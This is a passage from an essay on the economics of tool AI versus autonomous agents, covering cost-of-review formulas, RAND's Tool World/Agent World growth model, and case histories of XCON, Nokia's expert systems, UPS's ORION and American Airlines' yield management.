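Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent that does nothing except communicate is a tool. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool and A is the set open to an agent, then A contains T. For any measure of value V:

(highest V in A) ≥ (highest V in T)

An agent does as well as a tool when acting doesn't help and can do better when it does. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough future to benefit from its exploration.

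The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and nobody can buy either. The buyer of a real agent pays for the mistakes it makes before it learns to hold back, for checks on whether it does, and for damages when it doesn't. The same reasoning would justify letting every bank clerk move any sum of money, since a clerk can always decline to use that authority.

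Suppose a wrong decision costs $2,000, and a reviewer costs $5 a case and catches 90% of errors. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, letting it act alone costs $20 a case in errors. With a reviewer, the cost is $5 plus $2 for the errors that slip through, so the tool is cheaper. If the software improves until it is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, acting alone costs $2 and review costs $5.20, so the agent is cheaper. The owner saves money by keeping the reviewer as long as:

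e > c / (d × L)

Here, e is the software's error rate, c is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L is the cost of an error. In this example, the threshold is about 0.28%.

Gwern could reply, correctly, that the best agent would ask for review exactly when it was worthwhile, but someone would first have to establish that the agent knows when to ask. In the formula, better software lowers e, which favours agents, but heavier liability raises L, which favours review, so demand for tools could last. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

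### The RAND model of tools and agents

Society's loss from doing without agents depends on how much faster they would make the economy grow. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report that the research organisation RAND published in October 2025, estimates this by comparing two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI never fully replaces a worker or a researcher. It makes human researchers more productive, and their discoveries raise output. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's work without supervision, in research as well as production, and firms can add more of them by buying more computers. The formulas for output, in slightly simplified notation, are:

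Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, and N is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. Because the second formula adds agents to people, an economy with enough computers no longer depends on the size of its population.

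Similarly, in research, a tool makes a human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, while a single AI agent is worth 1 to 20 human researchers. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

Nobody has good data on most of the quantities that describe AI, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The number of agents that a unit of computing power could support varied by a factor of 1,000 and had the largest effect on the gap between the two worlds.

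Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for an economy without AI. The gap between the two worlds averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6, and by 2045 Agent World's gross domestic product (GDP) was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and in those runs the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

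The average of 3.6 is much higher than the typical result because compounding magnifies the extreme runs. A gap of 3.8 points compounded over 20 years gives 1.038^20, or about 2.1, and the median gap gives about 1.7. If two runs had gaps of 0 and 7.6 points, their average gap would also be 3.8 points, but Agent World would end up the same size as Tool World in one and 4.3 times as large in the other, for an average of about 2.7. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World finished several orders of magnitude larger. A single run in which it finished 1,000 times as large would add about 1 to the average of all 1,000 runs.

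Sytsma acknowledges that his assumptions determine the direction of the result. By definition, the supply of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. He also assumes that the agents are aligned (they reliably serve human purposes) and that the economy adapts to them without disruption. Finally, he assumes a limit on how much a tool can help a researcher, which rules out Aguirre's belief that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI.

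Sytsma describes Tool World as a world of narrow systems, but his equations don't include breadth. Tool World would include a general-purpose chatbot that only gives advice but exclude a narrow fraud filter that blocks payments by itself. Aguirre's proposal would allow both systems, so it should cost less than the gap between the two worlds.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make nearly the opposite assumption about bottlenecks. They treat the tasks in an economy as complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Even if machines did unlimited amounts of every task but one, total output couldn't exceed the output of the remaining task. Amdahl's law is a special case of their formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one half.

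Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has historically across American business. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, they project that growth will eventually explode, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

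This suggests that agents would add fairly little to growth until they could do nearly everything. Similarly, in Sytsma's runs, the gains were marginal where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but reached 25 percentage points a year or more by 2045 where they made up at least 90%. A society that kept to tools might therefore give up little growth at first but much more later.

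Sytsma also calculated how much larger Tool World's output would have to be to compensate society for forgoing agents. He took the present value of output up to 2045 in each run, discounting the future at 8% a year. He then found each world's certainty equivalent, the smaller guaranteed amount that a risk-averse planner would accept in place of the uncertain range of outcomes. The compensation is the increase in Tool World's output that would make the two certainty equivalents equal.

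The answer was 23%, or about 2.8 times 2025 GDP, for a planner who hardly minds risk, and 10%, or about 1.2 times 2025 GDP, for a very cautious one. Caution lowers the figure because much of Agent World's average advantage comes from a few explosive runs, and a cautious planner puts little value on a small chance of enormous wealth.

These amounts are totals for the whole period. Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest. For example, if a planner valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times annual GDP, tools would break even by reducing its probability by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The required compensation rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

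### Society's gain and one firm's gain

These figures compare a world that uses agents with a world that doesn't, and Sytsma leaves strategic rivalry out of the model. They therefore don't measure competitive pressure, which depends on what a single firm gains by switching to agents while its rivals keep using tools, and on what it loses if its rivals switch first.

A large gain for society may put little pressure on a firm. Much of Agent World's growth comes from new ideas, which other firms can copy, so a company that pays for an automated laboratory may keep only a small part of the benefit. A small gain can also create a lot of pressure. Suppose every insurer spends $7 a claim on review and errors, and one cuts this to $6 by dropping review. It can undercut the others and take their customers. Once every insurer has dropped review, competition passes the dollar saved on to policyholders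 and no insurer is more profitable than before, but any insurer that refused would have lost its business.

A firm may switch to an agent even when the switch leaves society worse off. In the earlier example of software that is wrong in 1% of cases, suppose the firm pays only $200 of the $2,000 that each error costs, and customers or bystanders bear the rest. Letting the software act alone then costs the firm $2 a case, compared with $5.20 with review, so the firm drops the review. The total cost to everyone rises from $7 to $20 a case.

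In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to spread, because computing keeps making work cheaper to automate while the cost of checking it depends on human time. They predict that a growing number of tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. For these tasks, a firm gains by using unchecked agents while other people share the risk. Their remedies include liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters. They also expect companies that can check and insure results to have an advantage, which would make checking profitable. Their model is theoretical, so it shows how such a market could work but not how large it would be.

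*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI laboratories make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Governments have a similar incentive when they fear that a rival will gain military power. Sytsma's companion report, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025), discusses international competition and suggests that governments could influence automation through labour organisations, professional standards and taxes.

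### Where the two sides part

Advocates and critics of tools disagree about several things on which commercial experience has some bearing:

- Whether narrow systems pay and last. Aguirre expects a huge industry of specialised products. Bostrom's argument suggests that the tasks are too numerous and change too quickly for separate software to keep up.
- Whether people check them. The safety case needs owners to carry out checks that catch serious failures, and to go on doing so after years without trouble. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool more.
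- Whether general models beat them. Drexler expected bounded services to leave little for a general agent to add. If a general-purpose model does a specialist product's own job better or more cheaply, a narrow supplier needs some other advantage to survive.
- Whether demand for tools can hold. Better software makes human approval look more wasteful, while law, liability and customers' distrust can make it worth paying for. The dispute is about which force is stronger, and it may have different answers in trading, medicine and law.

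The answers could help one proposal and damage another. If narrow products sell well but their owners let them act without approval, customers will have rejected Karnofsky's restriction, but Aguirre's proposal could still work. If general models replace narrow ones but people still decide whether to act on their recommendations, Karnofsky's version of tool AI would survive, but a strategy that depends on narrow products would not.

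## Expert systems: what they saved, what they cost to maintain and how many lasted

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON to work out which components each computer order needed. The program did one narrow job, and in its early years a person checked its output before anyone acted on it. By every account it saved DEC a lot of money. But it needed far more work after it was finished than before, and few owners of other expert systems were willing to pay for that.

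### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

DEC let customers choose the parts for their computers from a long list. In 1979 the list for one model, the VAX-11/780, had 420 entries, and most of the systems DEC sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part or included parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors corrected each order and drew a plan for the technicians who built the machine. This work held up production, and DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program to do it.

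John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University tried if-then rules instead. After about three months he had a demonstration program, then called R1, whose 250 rules could handle simple orders. Five months later it had 750 rules. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, puts the total effort up to that point at less than one person-year. He also admits to some luck, because he and DEC nearly began with the PDP-11, an older product line with more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thinks DEC would never have adopted the program if they had started there.

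In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC started using it in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December, DEC's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of those reports were false alarms or caused by faulty input, which leaves about 24% of orders where the rules or the component data were wrong. McDermott explained that the 50 test orders had been a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The program later improved, and *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University course page, gives its accuracy by 1986 as 95–98%.

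In those early months XCON was a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became its "supervisor" and passed only its correct diagrams to the technicians.

Estimates of what XCON saved vary. A Middlesex University course page reports $25 million a year, while a blog post is titled *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*. Both repeat somebody else's estimate. The blog post says XCON processed 80,000 orders a year at its peak in 1986, but the course page says it had processed 80,000 in total by then. If 80,000 was the yearly number, $40 million comes to $500 an order. If it was the total for seven years, the average was about 11,400 orders a year, and $25 million comes to about $2,200 an order. The lower annual estimate may therefore imply a larger saving per order.

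DEC also had reasons to favor a large savings figure. Polit (1984), a DEC employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON gave the company the image of a leading practitioner of AI. DEC sold computers to other firms building expert systems, and a newsletter report, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), says DEC considered this business promising.

Still, either estimate would justify DEC's decision to keep XCON. Twelve people looked after the program in its first year. At an assumed $100,000 each in pay and overheads, they would have cost $1.2 million that year. A tenth of the lower savings estimate would have covered that.

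### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

For most companies, the size of that group would have been the bigger problem. McDermott had needed less than a person-year to make the program good enough to use, and DEC then assigned 12 people to it full-time. One managed the group, three collected data on components, five maintained and extended the rules, and three helped other departments use the program. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system, and warned that a system nobody updated would quickly become obsolete.

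| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's formal test |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a first rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all US assembly plants |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Handles every VAX-11 system made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under development |

About 250 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 gave the program new duties, and only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. For example, a plant manager complained in July that the program added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main things DEC had wanted it to do. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the plant preferred to build what it could while it asked the customer about the missing parts. McDermott's team therefore made the program configure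 such orders twice, with and without the extra parts. Other new rules dealt with customers who wanted many near-identical machines, and with the layout of cabinets in a customer's room.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year. If each change took half a day to write and test, the changes would occupy about seven people full-time. DEC kept bringing out new products, so XCON would have needed many of these changes even if every rule had been perfect when it was written.

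The cost of upkeep depends on how often the facts change, and hardly at all on how many cases the program handles. If upkeep costs $1.2 million a year, a company with 80,000 orders a year pays $15 an order and a company with 800 pays $1,500. A program as good as XCON could therefore have been a bad investment for a smaller computer maker with an equally complicated catalogue.

### Why each change got harder

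Supporters of expert systems said that rules were easy to add because each one included the conditions for applying it. McDermott found this largely true in the early years. For instance, he added the customer-specific rules with almost no change to existing ones. But Soloway and colleagues report that XCON became increasingly difficult to change as it grew, although it still performed satisfactorily.

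The difficulty comes from how the program chooses a rule. XCON's language, OPS, compares all the rules with the facts in memory on every cycle. When two rules match and one uses all the facts the other uses plus more, OPS gives priority to the more specific one. Suppose a general rule puts any circuit board in the next free slot, and an engineer adds a rule that puts boards for connecting terminals next to their sockets. The general rule no longer controls those boards, although nobody has edited it. If another engineer later improves the general rule, the terminal boards won't benefit. If somebody deletes the special rule by mistake, the program will go back to putting terminal boards in the next free slot instead of stopping with an error.

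The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 750 rules make about 281,000 pairs and 6,200 rules make about 19.2 million. Most pairs never affect each other, because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask. If the 6,200 rules fell into 100 equal groups that never affected one another, an engineer would have only 189,100 pairs to check. But all the groups read and change the same memory, so an engineer couldn't safely assume that a change in one group would have no effect on the others.

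Many rules also specified the order of work. The University of Texas at Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* gives an invented rule in XCON's style for choosing a power supply. The engineering part checks that the cabinet needs enough current and has enough space. The rest checks that the goal at that point is to choose a power supply, deletes that goal once the choice is made, and sets a new goal of choosing a power cord. Someone who changes this rule could get the electrical facts right and still break the order of work.

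A former DEC engineer who helped bring XCON into the company described the trouble with adding rules to it in a reader comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a history of the industry by one of its former analysts. McDermott would visit and add new rules he had learned from an expert, and the program would then get stuck in a loop. Finding the cause took hours. Eventually the rules shared a counter that forced them to run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the purpose of letting the program choose the order itself. This is one person's memory from long afterwards and is less positive than McDermott's account, but it fits DEC's later behaviour.

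DEC tried to reduce the problem by rewriting the program. McDermott's 1980 rewrite took four person-months and cut the number of rules from 750 to 500, mostly by removing unnecessary tests and merging rules that did the same thing. He predicted that more rewrites would follow. By 1987 DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had developed to make maintenance easier. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the upkeep of XCON a "nightmare" and explains that large sets of rules are hard to understand and modify because they usually don't specify what each rule is for.

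Yen and colleagues propose rules that name an operation, such as displaying the status of a car, and separate methods that describe how to do it. A programmer can then add a warning about low brake fluid without changing the rule that triggers the display. Better languages of this kind can reduce the work each change takes. They can also avoid some changes by letting programmers state a fact once instead of in ten rules, but programmers must still update the system when a manufacturer changes its products.

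### How many systems lasted

Gill surveyed by telephone an important subset of the commercial systems in the 1987 catalogue. By 1992 their owners had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, and only about a third still thrived. If the losses were steady, about 20% of the remaining systems disappeared each year, and half were gone in a little over three years. A buyer who needed five years to recover the cost of a system would usually have lost money.

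The rate for all projects was presumably worse, because many never reached regular use. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe their own program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. It turned astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters needed for scheduling. Three years later, Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred medium or large working systems in the United States and several thousand small ones. The technology had certainly spread by then, but the count came from a newsletter for expert-system developers and was likely to be generous.

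Gill found that so many systems were short-lived mainly because of managerial problems, not because they missed technical or economic targets. Users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. If he is right, better management could have saved many of these systems, so the survival rate makes narrow systems look worse than they were.

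But trouble with developers and handovers is also a drawback of custom-built software. If a company's specialist in a standard product leaves, the supplier still has people who understand it, whereas a custom system's specialist may be the only person who does. Nurminen and colleagues cite research on 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. Such systems are cheap to build, but the company can lose its only knowledge of how one works when the developer resigns.

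DEC's experience suggests what it takes to avoid this. Its maintenance group began knowing little about AI and nothing about the programming language, and Polit says the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. When a related program for sales staff arrived, the existing group had no time for it, so DEC had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A company with one modest expert system could hardly do the same.

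Whether such a loss counts as managerial or economic depends on how the cost of a replacement compares with the system's savings. Suppose two firms each lose the only engineer who understands their system, and finding and training another would cost each firm $100,000. One system saves $150,000 a year after normal upkeep, so a replacement would pay for itself in eight months, and dropping the system is bad management. The other saves $20,000 a year, so recovering the money would take five years, longer than most of the systems in Gill's survey lasted, and dropping it is sensible economics. Both owners could truthfully tell an interviewer that they had lost their developer.

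Other research gives money a larger role. Nurminen and colleagues summarise Millett and Powell's study of one anonymous company, which found that the main causes of failure were poor project control, too little money and staff for maintenance, and financial constraints. Of these, only poor project control is clearly managerial.

When a company stops using a system because its priorities changed, the system's narrowness can be part of the reason. DXCON, for example, had no other use once Nokia's fixed-exchange business declined. Another department could have used a general-purpose product.

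Users' refusal to accept a program fits Gill's explanation much better, since users can reject a program whether or not it was custom-built. His survey is good evidence that most of these systems could do their jobs, but weaker evidence that they were worth their full cost, including the cost of keeping people who could maintain them.

### What Nokia's users kept

The eight Nokia systems, all begun between 1986 and 1990, show in more detail which parts of a program lasted. A larger share of them survived than of the systems in Gill's survey, but their builders chose them for the study because they were influential and widely used, so their survival rate is weak evidence about expert systems in general. The table gives their status at the time of the study.

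| System | Job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | In use, sold by a spin-off company as Design++ |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Its interface in use as part of a circuit simulator, with a separate company since 1998 |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to a separate company in 1992, which merged with the computer firm ICL in 1996; later use uncertain |
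| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Regular use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | Regular use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding information in technical documents | In use, supplied with Nokia's network equipment |
| MATIAS | Analysing farm loan applications | Regular use at a Finnish bank; later use uncertain |

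RFT had three parts. The first, which users kept, was an interface that let engineers draw and change circuits on the screen. The second used rules to operate several awkward design programs for the engineer. It worked in pilot cases but was too inflexible, and it confused people by hiding too much. The third was supposed to design circuits automatically from experienced engineers' knowledge. It was fairly easy to prototype, but its rules were very hard to keep up to date, and it couldn't handle changes in an engineer's goals during the work.

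Much the same happened with Nokia Planner. It could schedule tasks automatically to finish a project as early as possible, but most users moved the tasks around by hand. CabCon, by contrast, generated cable designs automatically but had no graphical interface, so engineers couldn't easily correct a design they didn't like. In almost all the projects, the developers had to settle for less automation than they had planned.

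Nurminen and colleagues conclude that users value automation only up to a point and ultimately want to be in control. This gives advocates of tools limited support, because the automatic solutions in these cases were often poor. Two of the systems, MATIAS and DMG, were highly automated and served non-experts. Bank staff who used MATIAS wanted a loan analysis and had little interest in how the program reached it. Nurminen and colleagues remark that ordinary users rely on such a program "more or less blindly", and that nobody needs to analyse an automatic solution if it is fully correct. So these users' wish for control may have come from the limits of 1980s software, and better software could weaken it.

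MATIAS and DMG were also the only two of the eight with a narrow scope. A developer with a fixed amount of time can automate a small job thoroughly or give partial help with a large one. At Nokia, narrowing the scope made it easier to remove the person, so a rule allowing only narrow products wouldn't necessarily have kept people in charge of decisions.

Narrow systems are also more vulnerable to change. If a new technology changes the job slightly, a narrow program can become unable to do it, while a broader program still covers most of it and an expert can fill the gaps. Nurminen and colleagues thought the earlier advice to choose stable subjects was unrealistic, but they agreed that repetition was essential, because a system that people use every day pays back its cost faster and gives its owner more reason to fund improvements.

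### The companies that sold the software

Suppliers of expert-system software sold shells, the reusable reasoning programs, and left buyers to supply and maintain the rules. In theory this was the best part of the business, because a supplier could sell the same program many times. But customers bought far less than the suppliers and their backers had expected.

Cutter Information Corp. compared its forecasts for 1989 with its estimates of companies' U.S. sales. The estimates came from vendors, customers and informal conversations, and its newsletter described the method as less than scientific.

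| Type of shell | Forecast for 1989 | Estimated sales in 1989 | Revenue in 1988 | Revenue in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, mostly $5,000–$8,000 | 7,000 copies | 4,500 copies | $23.5 million | $30 million |
| For mainframe computers | 400 copies | 237 copies | $11 million | $22 million |

Together the two categories brought in about $52 million, around 50% more than the year before. That total leaves out cheap shells, hardware and consulting, so it isn't directly comparable with the $4 billion forecast that Gill mentions. But it does show that suppliers could fail in a growing market if they had built their businesses for a much larger one. Several went out of business in 1987 and 1988, even as the companies that used expert systems were becoming more confident in them.

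Price competition was severe at the bottom of the market, where the dominant product, VP-Expert, cost $249 and often less. Many of its buyers were schools. A mid-sized shell brought in only about $6,700 a copy. A customer who then paid an engineer for a year to write rules would have spent many times that on custom work, none of which went to the shell's supplier. The suppliers had kept the part of the business that was easy to copy and easy for competitors to undercut.

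Teknowledge, one of the best-known start-ups, sold a shell derived from MYCIN, a famous research program that advised doctors on antibiotics. According to Software Memories, the company raised a lot of money with the backing of prominent Stanford professors but did little to make rules easier to maintain. Its standard demonstration used about 40 rules to choose a wine for a meal. When an analyst suggested something more serious, the company said it didn't have the resources. He came to see this as a warning about how hard the technology was to use, but only after he had earned his largest investment-banking bonus by helping Teknowledge raise money.

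IntelliCorp sold a more elaborate shell called KEE, in which developers could represent equipment as objects with properties. The company later switched from expert systems to general object-oriented programming, which the analyst thought suited its product better. Inference Corporation tried a similar change without success. Aion arrived a little later and lasted longer than these companies, perhaps because its shell ran on the IBM mainframes that large firms already owned.

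The companies that made special hardware were in a worse position. Many AI researchers wrote programs in a language called LISP, and firms such as Symbolics built computers to run it. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a record of a meeting of the industry's pioneers, Fritz Kunze, whose company Franz sold LISP software, remembers these machines selling for about $100,000. He said the US Defense Department had told its contractors to buy them because it wanted AI in its weapons. Commercial customers were harder to persuade. By 1990, the newsletter publisher Cutter Information Corp. expected the use of LISP machines to fall steadily as companies moved their expert systems to ordinary computers. Symbolics eventually went out of business. Cutter was sure that Lucid, the leading seller of LISP for other companies' machines, would survive, but it went bankrupt too.

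In-house projects may have done much better than the suppliers. At a small conference in 1984, a man from United Airlines said his company's own flight-pricing system was earning more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed he had misspoken, though others in the room believed him. Without accounts to support it, the figure is weak evidence. But if it was even partly true, one user gained more in a year than all the sellers of mid-sized and mainframe shells took in during 1989.

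### What survived as business-rules software

Expert-system shells are still sold under another name. Software Memories notes that people would now call them rules engines, and that Neuron Data, one of the later start-ups, ended up as part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. Businesses use this software to apply their own policies, such as who may have a loan and on what terms.

Rules suit this work better than they suited engineering. A program that designs cables needs knowledge that an expert may never have put into words, and Nurminen and colleagues found that objects and formulas expressed it better than rules did. MATIAS was the only one of their eight systems in which if-then rules succeeded. Most of the knowledge it needed was already in the bank's documents on loan policy and government regulations. A bank also knows when its policy changes, while a manufacturer may discover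 a missing rule only when a machine doesn't fit together.

Even so, MATIAS was hard to maintain. Policy software avoids much of the work of discovering rules, but somebody still has to find every rule that a new regulation affects and check how the changed rules work together. Banks and insurers can accept that work because they process very many similar cases and have to apply their policies consistently with or without software.

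Other parts of the technology were absorbed into ordinary software. Nurminen and colleagues found that an expert system was usually most useful as a small component of a larger program, written in the same conventional programming language. They consider graphical interfaces and the habit of building software in small steps with frequent user feedback to be among the most valuable long-term results of the 1980s boom. Both became standard in the software industry, so a count of surviving expert systems understates what customers gained. It does not understate what suppliers gained, because they could not charge for ideas that any software company could copy.

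## Operations research: why some narrow optimisation systems paid for decades

The American parcel company UPS uses a program called ORION to choose the order in which its drivers make their deliveries. Like XCON, it is a custom-built system that does one job for one company, and it took far more work than its designers expected. But UPS had 55,000 drivers in the United States who could use it every working day, so cutting a few miles from each route saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

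### How ORION plans a route

A typical UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Ten stops can be visited in 3.6 million different orders, and for 120 stops the number of orders has 199 digits. Some customers also pay for delivery by a certain time, which can rule out the shortest route. Mathematicians call this the travelling salesman problem with time windows.

Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, state the problem as minimising a total cost. In simplified notation:

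cost = travel + waiting + penalty for lateness + penalty for leaving the usual order

Travel cost includes mileage and the driver's time. The penalties let a route break a rule if obeying it would cost more than the penalty. If arriving late to one customer carries a $10 penalty and arriving on time requires a $15 detour, the cheapest route arrives late.

UPS accepted good routes without proof that they were the best possible, because an exact method would have taken too long. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS about $15 million a year.

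UPS keeps the details of its search method secret, but the method combines several published techniques. Most are forms of local search, which starts with a complete route, makes a small change and keeps the change if it lowers the cost. One kind of change cuts the route in two or more places and reconnects the pieces differently. Another takes out a group of stops and puts them back in better positions.

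Local search can get stuck on a route that no small change improves, even though a very different route would be cheaper. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a worse route. In its standard form, it accepts a change that adds Δ to the cost with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts high and gradually falls. A change that adds $1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is $1, but less than a 1% chance when T is 20 cents. The search therefore tries very different routes early on and makes almost only improvements near the end.

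### Why the first version failed

The first version did well in laboratory tests. A team then spent several months following its routes in a car and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed too much from day to day and didn't account for where the parcels were in the van. They also put some business deliveries at the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting parcels from those customers. The maps often had the wrong customer locations and journey times. The team had 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

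UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules for what made a good route. The team disagreed so strongly about this that progress stopped for a while. They then spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single driver, and eventually decided to keep each customer near their usual place in the delivery order. They also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

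In engineers' terms, the first version could pass verification and still fail validation, because the problem it solved left out much of what drivers needed. Builders of expert systems also had trouble getting unwritten knowledge out of specialists. UPS had an advantage because it didn't need a separate rule for every street. A few general constraints could express most of what its drivers knew, and its delivery records supplied the numbers for each customer.

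Deployment was still slow. Only 21 drivers used ORION in 2008 and 268 in 2011. The number reached 7,150 in 2013, and UPS expected all 55,000 drivers to be using it by the end of 2016. Holland and colleagues say the whole effort took nearly ten years.

The team first estimated that correcting the data and training the driver would take 17 working days per route, and later reduced this to six. With one route per driver, six days per route adds up to 330,000 working days, or about 1,300 years of work for one person. At the peak, 700 people worked full-time on deployment, supported by a central staff of 100. Jack Levis, the UPS manager who championed the system, told Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that deployment took about twice as much effort as building the system, because UPS had to get so many drivers to use it.

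### Checking the savings

In *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research, estimated that ORION cost $250 million. Holland and colleagues later put the cost at $295 million. By December 2015, ORION had saved UPS $320 million in total, and UPS expected to save $300–$400 million a year once every driver used the system.

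The published figures for ORION's savings are roughly consistent. Levis said that cutting one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. At that rate, saving $300–$400 million a year would require cutting six to eight miles per driver per day. UPS separately reported a reduction of 100 million miles a year, which is 7.3 miles a day for each of 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, worth about $364 million.

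The figures are therefore consistent, but they all come from UPS. A finance group with no stake in the project estimated and verified the benefits, and it reported to the chief financial officer. That is better than an estimate from the project team, but it is not an outside audit.

Most of the dollar savings depend on drivers' time. Cutting one mile per driver per day avoids 13.75 million miles a year, so a saving of $50 million works out at $3.64 a mile. Each mile avoided saves about a tenth of a gallon of fuel, worth 30 cents at an assumed $3 a gallon. The remaining $3.34 is equivalent to about three minutes of a driver's time, at the value UPS gives a minute of driving. UPS gains from those minutes only if it pays for fewer hours or fits in more deliveries, so the dollar savings are less certain than the reduction in mileage.

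Even so, ORION was almost certainly a good investment. If all 100 support staff stayed on permanently at an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, about 3% of the expected savings.

ORION gives advice, but human control costs UPS very little here because somebody has to drive the van anyway. Levis said UPS encouraged drivers to use their own judgement, and Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can do better than the program. But UPS measures drivers on whether they follow the recommended route and how they use overrides, which limits their freedom in practice. Levis also wanted ORION to decide which van should carry each parcel and to update routes during the day. The program's success encouraged UPS to automate more decisions, but all of them were about moving parcels.

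### Yield management at American Airlines

American Airlines began researching how to manage seat reservations in the early 1960s. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how the airline split the work into three problems. The first was how far to overbook each flight, since some passengers don't turn up. The second was how many seats to sell at a discount. The third, traffic management, was how to divide seats between passengers making different journeys, such as those flying one leg and those connecting to another flight.

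An airline earns more when it knows which discount sales to refuse. Suppose a tourist offers $100 today for a seat that a business traveller might buy next week for $300. If the chance of the later sale is 20%, holding the seat is worth $60 on average, so the airline should take the $100. If the chance is 40%, holding it is worth $120, so the airline should refuse the discount. With these fares, Littlewood's rule is to sell now if the chance is below one in three and wait if it is above. The airline estimates that chance from past bookings.

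American Airlines estimated the system's benefit at $1.4 billion over three years, or about $470 million a year, and expected more than $500 million a year afterwards. The estimate depends on what the airline would have earned without the system, which nobody could observe directly.

Some of the gain probably came from competitors. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes Donald Burr, who ran the low-fare airline People Express. He said the airline was profitable until American introduced its "Ultimate Super Savers" fares, and then began losing $50 million a month. Burr had a reason to blame a rival instead of his own decisions, but his explanation makes sense, because yield management let American match low fares on seats that would otherwise have flown empty while still charging business travellers more. Competitive pressure can therefore force companies to adopt narrow software, just as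 it can with general agents.

Yield management also became almost entirely automatic. Staff could review the forecasts and adjust the limits, but an airline couldn't have someone approve every booking. American gained from a system that was very narrow and had a good deal of autonomy, which Aguirre's proposal would allow but Karnofsky's would not.

### What the Edelman total measures

American and UPS both won the Franz Edelman Award, the best-known prize for applied operations research. INFORMS, which runs the award, reports in *Franz Edelman Award for Achievement in Advanced Analytics, Operations Research, and Management Science* that finalists' projects have produced more than $419 billion in cumulative benefits.

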